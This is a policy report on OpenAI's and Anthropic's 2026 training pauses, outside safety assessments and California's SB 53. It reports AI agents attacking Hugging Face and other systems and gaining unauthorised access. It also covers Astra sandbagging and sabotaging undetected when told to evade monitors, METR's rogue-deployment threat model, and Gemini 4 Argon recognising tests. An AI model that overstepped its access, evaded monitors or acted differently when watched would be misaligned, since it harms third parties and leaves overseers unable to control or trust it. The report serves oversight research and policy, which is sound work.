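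Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that on July 20 OpenAI also discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. No monitors were reading the agents' reasoning in that test, so OpenAI could fix the problem it had found in one part of the company and still miss a worse one elsewhere. After a suspension, someone should check whether systems it did not cover could fail in the same way.

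### Astra, from warning to release

After its models attacked Hugging Face and four other services in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided task by task what could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Kahn dates this pause to late July, but OpenAI announced it only on August 18, after it had ended.

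Astra, which played no part in the attack, gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. On August 7, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

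OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. It may have been the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

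While much of the work on Astra was on hold, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the more secure systems first. This order made sense, because if safety research also stops during a pause, the company can be no better prepared when the pause ends.

The company had also built a new monitoring system, in which simple detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. In the most serious cases, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

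Monitoring requires additional computing power, equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to produce their output. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI would therefore get about a sixth less output from its models (1 − 1/1.2). Unlike a two-week pause, this reduction lasts as long as the monitors are on. OpenAI is not passing the cost of monitoring on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

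The full cost of the summer's delays is unknown. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts estimated investigating the Hugging Face attack alone used $4 million to $15 million of computing power.

On August 28, OpenAI restarted its largest run of reinforcement learning, meant for future versions of Astra, while continuing to hold back some smaller experiments. On September 1, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It had also scored 100 percent on an existing test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a private version from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra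 easily beat GPT-5.6 Sol on that too.

OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough and released Astra on September 3. One of its better arguments came from a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

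The evidence about monitoring was less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI replied, fairly, that it had found this mostly by instructing the model to misbehave, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, Astra was the model that most needed monitoring, and part of the monitoring OpenAI had spent the summer expanding worked less well on it.

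Outsiders also cannot calculate how long OpenAI delayed Astra, because it had not announced a release date before the warning of August 7. If it had planned to launch in mid-August, the safety work delayed the release by about three weeks. If it had always planned to launch in September, the work may not have delayed the release at all. A developer could settle this question by giving its planned date to an outside assessor in confidence.

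### The pause of September 20

Seventeen days after Astra's release, an unreleased model reached an outside chatbot. Kahn concluded that the security improvements made in August had not been enough. OpenAI acknowledged a "gap in our controls over network restrictions" and stopped training and testing its most capable models.

This time OpenAI set a clear condition for resuming, which was to confirm that the gap was closed and carry out more red-teaming of the whole system. OpenAI later reported that the pause ended on October 1, after 11 days. The condition was much better than a promise to wait two weeks, because red-teamers might find related gaps that the original incident had not revealed. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident within five days, but it also judged for itself whether it had met the condition.

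Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent might also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to Kahn's questions about this when the article appeared. A company that pauses because of one incident should search its records for others before it resumes, and say publicly how far back it looked.

### Anthropic's quieter pauses

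On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a mistake in an outside organisation's test environment that had given the models internet access. Separately, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI discovered on July 28 that agents in one of its tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". One of the models involved was Claude Mythos 5.

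On August 14, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. On August 31, it disclosed that it had paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks, it had stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for unreleased models. It had also paused outside cyber tests of those models and, briefly, its own tests. Most of the training had resumed by then, but some environments still awaited a manual review or better monitoring, according to OODA Loop.

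The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because Anthropic's August 14 argument was about the growing capabilities of its models, while it had paused training over faults in its environments and security. But a reader of the earlier statement could easily have believed that Anthropic had not slowed down at all, and outsiders could not check the pause because they learned of it only when it was mostly over.

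The pauses addressed a real weakness. In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, pointed out that Anthropic admitted it had been building training environments faster than it could check them and that more than 10 percent were flawed. They thought this detail more informative than Anthropic's description of a model "willing" to cause harm. It also suggests that limiting training to environments staff have checked would be a better condition for resuming than the passage of time.

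Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. These engineers could otherwise have been building products to sell.

### What the sceptics argue

Some observers think that calling a model too dangerous to release is partly a way to advertise it. B2B News (2026) reported this criticism of Anthropic, which had described its models as unusually powerful. But when the government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic argued that rival models could do the same things. These claims are compatible if the first was about the model as a whole and the second about the jailbreak that worried officials, but sceptics were understandably unimpressed. A warning that is good publicity can still be true, and the best reply to the sceptics is AISI's test of Mythos, because the institute doesn't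 profit from Anthropic's sales.

A company might also limit a release because it has too few chips to serve everyone. A shortage may have influenced Anthropic in April, and outsiders lack the figures to rule it out. It cannot be the whole explanation, because a company that only lacked chips could have raised its prices or started a waiting list instead of choosing institutions that needed time to strengthen their defences. By June, Anthropic also had enough capacity to offer Fable 5 to the public. In OpenAI's case, halting training could free some chips to serve customers, which would make the pause less of a sacrifice than it looks, but the new monitors use computing power every day.

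Government pressure clearly explains the restriction on GPT-5.6 and the withdrawal of Fable 5. It explains Astra's delay less well. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. But the administration was working on a process for reviewing new models, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The company may have preferred to restrict itself before officials did.

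Investors could have encouraged caution too. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and another incident like the attack on Hugging Face could have put off buyers. If so, the market rewarded safety in this case, but it might not when a delay threatens sales and no recent accident is in the news.

The most serious objection is that the delays lasted only weeks. Astra came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6, which suggests that the industry has not slowed down. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, replied that it matters whether developers give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard, not whether they wait for a fixed period. A short delay can also bring much of the benefit of a longer one. If each week of testing removes half of the remaining flaws, three weeks remove 87.5 percent of the original flaws, and a fourth removes only another 6.25 percent.

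That arithmetic works for flaws that testers know how to find, but not for problems that no one yet knows how to solve, such as proving that a very capable model will behave well when it has a chance to escape supervision. OpenAI's record supports the sceptics on this point, because its two-week pause in the summer ended before the company had found the network gap behind the September 20 incident. A longer pause might not have revealed the gap either, but a pause that ended only after successful red-teaming would have had a better chance.

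### Written rules and improvised decisions

Astra is the clearest case of a delay that followed a written rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had required safeguards during the development of a Critical model since April 2025, well before OpenAI knew Astra would need them. OpenAI cited the framework on August 7, tightened security before it was sure the model had crossed the Critical threshold, and held back some of the work. But it still had to decide what safeguards a Critical model needed while the delay was under way, so it improvised the condition for resuming.

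The rule may have applied even earlier. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some AI safety experts suggested the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed the Critical threshold. Their case was reasonable, since the threshold covers a model that is given only a general goal and devises and carries out a new attack on a well-defended target. If the experts were right, OpenAI should have treated its two-week pause as required by the framework. Instead, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

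The delay to OpenAI's open-weight model was partly improvised. Staff tested for a danger level defined in the framework, but Altman decided to take extra time without citing a rule that required it. The September pause was also partly improvised. OpenAI's August monitoring procedure set out when staff should stop a suspicious run, but the company went beyond it by halting all its most capable models.

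OpenAI and Anthropic improvised the other delays. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, and both companies stopped training that summer in response to accidents. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and suspended staff access to its long-running model after seeing it misbehave. Anthropic's November pause on general releases was also discretionary.

By improvising, the companies could act quickly on dangers they had not anticipated in their frameworks. But they might decide differently next time if a rival is about to launch or the incident is less embarrassing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

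After an emergency, a company can turn an improvised decision into a rule. OpenAI started to do this during its September pause, when it published its guidelines for safety cases in training. It could add a simpler rule based on its own experience. If a model gained unauthorised access to an outside system, OpenAI would stop all training and testing with the same security setup until a team that did not build that setup had tried and failed to break it.

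## Opening the company to outside assessors

A separate team inside the company can try to break a setup it did not build, but its members still answer to executives who want the release to go ahead. An external assessor, an organisation that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims, has more freedom to report bad news. However, it needs the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public, and the terms of that permission largely determine what it can find.

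### Four exercises called an audit

People use "audit" for anything from a few days of tests on one model to an inspection of the whole company. These exercises need different access and support different conclusions.

| Exercise | Access it needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one model before release | The final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's written reasoning | What the model can do in the assessor's tests | How the developer uses and monitors the model internally |
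| Reviewing the developer's methods | Test designs, data, transcripts, and meetings with researchers | Whether the developer's tests would probably reveal a danger | Whether the model should be released |
| Reviewing a risk report | The unredacted report and the evidence behind it | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Dangers that the developer did not consider or disclose |
| Examining the whole company | Internal models, records, live systems and staff | Whether safeguards work in practice and staff follow the rules | Anything outside the agreed scope |

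In June 2026, METR evaluated a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) received the final version, a version with the safeguards removed, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims. It could measure the model's capabilities through a programming interface, but it could not see OpenAI's internal systems. A test of this kind could not have revealed the missing monitoring behind the Hugging Face attack the next month.

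Some model tests rely on expert judgement instead of scores. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried their own biological scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that answered any request. They then rated how useful the models' guidance would be to people with different levels of experience.

A review of methods suits experiments that outsiders can't repeat. Few organisations outside the main developers have the equipment and skills to retrain a large model to be as dangerous as possible, so OpenAI ran this experiment on the open-weight model itself and asked assessors to criticise it.

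*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "audit" more strictly, as a rigorous third-party check of whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet the relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, which they recommend as the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important, so every assessment so far has depended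 to some extent on the developer's honesty.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They therefore have a stake in the idea, but also first-hand experience of the limits they describe.

### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the most detailed public rules on choosing a reviewer. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and everyone above them must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also must not be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone at the company. Reviewers need expertise in how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead.

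The policy also warns against reviewers whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because an assessor that takes no money may still depend on being invited back. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that payment never depends on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, but an assessor can still hope to be hired again. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more honestly once the factories they audited no longer chose and paid them.

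Anthropic must commission a full external review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. The Trust can also request a review at any time. After Anthropic announced in November that it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, the plans attached to that threshold also called for outside review of its reports, even those that are not significantly redacted.

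The reviewers see nearly everything in the report, including sensitive material. Anthropic may withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep back to protect its legal rights. The reviewers then publish their view of the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise write what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

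OpenAI's older contracts gave it much more control. Extracts it published in November 2025 show that assessors had to get its written approval before publishing anything, and that the results of tests on unreleased models were its confidential information. OpenAI said it checked publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Both are legitimate concerns, but a company with an approval clause can also block a report for a worse reason without anyone finding out. OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

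A developer may also ask for time to repair a flaw before the assessor describes it publicly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI included this among seven principles for outside assessors that it published in September. Publishing details of an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers, so some delay is reasonable. A fixed limit on the delay would stop the company from using an unfinished repair to postpone bad news indefinitely.

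The rules are weakest on what happens after a disagreement. Anthropic's reviewers can publish their objections, but the policy does not require executives to answer them or change their plans. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies make a named senior employee accountable for the response and publish which recommendations they will adopt. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to the government.

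### METR's review of OpenAI's open-weight tests

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model in August 2025, METR reviewed the experiments in which OpenAI staff had tried to make the model dangerous. METR read an early draft of the study, descriptions of the training data and transcripts from an earlier model, and then questioned the researchers. OpenAI asked METR only for improvements to the tests that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not ask whether it should release the model.

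METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent, including one about ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. The test was important because o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had outperformed experts on the other three biology tests but not on this one. OpenAI found that an older version of the test had overestimated performance, fixed it and retested all the models. It also trained the open-weight model on biology protocols with deliberate errors, so that a low score would reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of practice.

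OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's breakdown lists eight as carried out and one as only partly addressed, an urgent recommendation to set clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. The assessors had helped improve the measurements, but they did not learn what result would have stopped the release.

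OpenAI also had METR remove a comparison between the published study and a confidential draft. METR said the edit did not change its conclusions. But the comparison had appeared in METR's discussion of the missing criteria, the issue it was least satisfied with, so readers lost some evidence about how OpenAI had responded.

### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at companies instead of individual releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI and how fast the AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what METR could disclose, and then published a joint report.

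METR investigated whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents could do harm, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It concluded that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to detect and shut down. METR expected this to become considerably easier within months. That July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which made METR's argument hard to dismiss as speculation, although it did not prove all of it.

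The companies had no right to approve the joint report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. However, they could redact or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company started the exercise and dropped out when it saw the findings.

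METR was unusually frank about the effect of these terms. It said that needing good relationships with companies had influenced the design and made it slower to challenge redactions. It also said it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies, but it stood by its conclusions. The report is good evidence about the general danger but poor evidence of which of the four companies is safest.

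### Anthropic's Risk Reports under review

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review changed several times as a result. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, again using an unredacted version. METR (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

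METR was more critical in May. Anthropic's February Risk Report had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, but METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic revised the report, and METR then updated its review, noting that the report still relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal research tests and a staff survey. METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

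Outside assessors can agree with a company that its model is safe and still criticize its reasons for thinking so. This matters because poor reasons will not help the company recognize when a later model is unsafe.

METR drew this distinction again on October 20, when it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Its best guess was that the company was right to call the risk from its July models low. But it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

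Each new model is more capable than the last, so a safety argument that relies on models' limited abilities gets weaker with every release unless safeguards improve at least as quickly.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR had its deepest access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

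The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models were less tuned to the tests than other developers' models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

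Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is also a factor of two, measured against a different baseline. The threshold lies well inside METR's range of uncertainty, so even eleven weeks of privileged access were not enough to determine whether the company had crossed it. Some of this uncertainty would remain even if Anthropic showed an assessor everything it had.

Readers of an outside assessment know even less than the assessors. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

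Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy, since publishing how to speed up AI research could make the danger worse. But secrecy also benefits the company commercially, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. Anyone who wanted to check that figure would have to trust METR, because most of the best evidence was missing.

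METR could at least compare Anthropic's public and private statements, and so notice a difference that an outsider with only the public report could not have seen. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

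In its review of the August report, METR also had the right to say whether redactions had affected its findings. Every assessor should insist on this right, which places very little burden on developers.

### Assessors inside the building

In an embedded assessment, outside assessors work with a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. They learn more when they can sit among the staff, follow up an odd result the same day and see systems that the developer would never let them reach remotely. Nuclear power, banking and drug manufacturing already use similar inspections.

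METR carried out the first one at a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

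In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and expects to test its monitors later.
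- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The assessments vary widely in size. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or roughly 100 person-weeks, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, and METR's first embedded exercise took three. Three person-weeks are enough to check only a small part of a company, though more time does not guarantee a good assessment.

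Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with selected tests, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training. OpenAI approves each assessor and decides any requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

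Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. This second restriction is more damaging, because examining internal models is a major reason to place assessors inside a company. To compensate, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it. The public therefore depends on the committee to read and act on whatever is left out of the published version.

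An assessor cannot publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessor can establish it independently, according to Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, the assessor may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip and honest mistakes. It also gives management some control over what may be the most candid evidence, though a report listing several refusals would itself embarrass the company.

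Critics think the programme falls short of Altman's promise, and Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule gives such employees good reason to hesitate before warning the assessors about a manager.

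OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI gave this access voluntarily, and few companies would let outsiders examine their largest training run. But Altman promised more access than this, and that promise is as much a commitment as one about releasing a model.

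Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a supplier that helps fix a system should not also certify it.

### Testing by governments

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do not depend on developers for business. OpenAI gave both institutes and several private assessors early versions of o3 and candidates for the final release, according to its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Seeing both early and late versions helps assessors because late changes to a model can make earlier test results out of date.

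OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two institutes' work on frontier abilities and biological safeguards with "concrete improvements in our systems". OpenAI is describing its own cooperation, but it has no obvious reason to claim falsely that outsiders found weaknesses in its safeguards.

Assessors that take no money from developers may still be denied access to their models. The UK institute reportedly had trouble getting the access that developers had promised it in 2023, and ITPro reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it in 2026. Withholding the model could also hurt Anthropic, because the institute's tests had supported the company's warnings about the earlier Mythos Preview.

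A successful test also doesn't bind the rest of the government. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 soon after its own testers had approved the model. The department may have learned something new, but a developer could reasonably ask what it gained from submitting to the test. Governments could avoid this doubt by stating what a test covers and what new evidence would reopen the decision.

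Outside testing can also create danger. Assessors sometimes need models with lowered safeguards to find out what the models can do. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. The UK institute discovered a similar failure in one of its own tests that July. An assessor therefore needs containment as strong as the developer's. This gives developers a fair argument for on-site work and makes it harder for small organisations to take part.

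### Weaknesses and possible remedies

Assessors often have too little time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time to test o3 than earlier models and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. METR said that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough to manage the risk.

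A short test can miss rare but serious misbehaviour. Suppose an assessor reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of a model's work and finds no serious misbehaviour. The assessor can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent (since 0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05). If the company gives the model a million tasks a day, there could still be up to 1,000 serious failures a day. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, so that assessors can accumulate evidence and check whether repairs last. Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold.

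That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, which is increasingly doubtful. In October 2026, Apollo Research found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less often than its predecessors. But it also mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, so Apollo was less confident that the improvement was real. In one case, the model greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". It also beat the human baselines on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage research and came close to the maximum score, so the tests could no longer show how capable it was.

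The best response is to rely less on staged tests. An embedded assessor can examine what models did during training and ordinary work, when they had less reason to think they were being watched. Apollo and METR plan to do this at OpenAI. It won't fully solve the problem, because a model may suspect that it is always being watched, but the assessor can at least compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour elsewhere.

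Assessors' dependence on the developer's goodwill is harder to fix. Everyone involved knows that an assessor that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. It is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic gave METR deeper access within months of METR's critical review in May, but Anthropic could have refused without legal consequences. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, rules against moving too quickly between auditing and industry jobs, and new ways to pay auditors. Illinois has gone further by requiring large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year.

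A reviewer can partly make up for redactions by reading the hidden evidence and saying whether it supports the conclusion and whether the developer had good reason to hide it. In its policy, Anthropic asks its reviewers to do both. Readers then have to trust one reviewer, so it would be better to let a second, chosen by someone else, see the same material. If the two disagreed about evidence that neither could publish, the public would be confused, but less so than if it had heard from only one.

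Very few organisations can carry out these outside assessments. METR has reviewed the internal risks of four large American developers in one exercise, investigated OpenAI's worst incident, examined Anthropic's pace and taken on two further assessments at OpenAI. A mistake in its methods could therefore affect how people judge several companies at once. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a non-profit body to oversee them, modelled on the one that supervises American financial auditors. More assessors would help only if they knew enough to disagree with the company, and the same researchers warn that rapid growth could turn auditing into box-ticking.

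### Has an outside finding changed a release?

No public record shows a private assessor's finding stopping or delaying the release of a model. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside assessments had "shaped deployment decisions", but the examples it gave were of better tests and additional evidence. For instance, the review of its open-weight model changed the experiments, and OpenAI then released the model. METR's criticism in May led Anthropic to revise a report about a model it had already assessed and approved.

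Governments have had a more visible effect than private assessors. Officials' concern about a jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. In both cases the government used power over the company that private assessors do not have.

Assessors may still have prevented harm in less visible ways. If Anthropic fixed the monitoring flaws that METR found in March, its later models ran under better supervision. A developer that expects a critical review may also fix a problem before the reviewers arrive. Neither effect would show up as a delayed launch, so the lack of public cases does not prove that assessment is useless. But without such cases, a developer should not cite an outside review as proof that someone could have stopped the launch.

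Outside reviewers, like internal ones, could be given more influence without a veto. If a reviewer found that a Risk Report did not support its conclusion, Anthropic could hold its next major release until the Trust had read the objection and the company's reply. The wait would let the Trust consider a strong objection while the decision was still open, and would delay the release by a few days if the objection was weak.

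The events of November 2026 are the closest example of an outside finding changing a company's course. METR published its estimate five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, and less than four weeks before the company paused general releases. But Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and it had its own data on the same trend. METR's assessment probably made the acceleration harder to play down. Only Anthropic's executives know whether the company would have paused without it.

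## Laws and shared rules that bind rivals too

An outside assessor can publish a warning but cannot make a company act on it. A law can require the company to act and put its rivals under the same duty.

### California's SB 53, step by step

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

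A large developer must publish a safety framework and "comply with" it, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. It must explain how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. It must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company.

The developer decides how strict the framework is. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Another analysis, for the State Assembly, calls the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

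A large developer that releases a new model must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. It can do this in a system card. For models used internally, the developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choice. The public cannot request these summaries.

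Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

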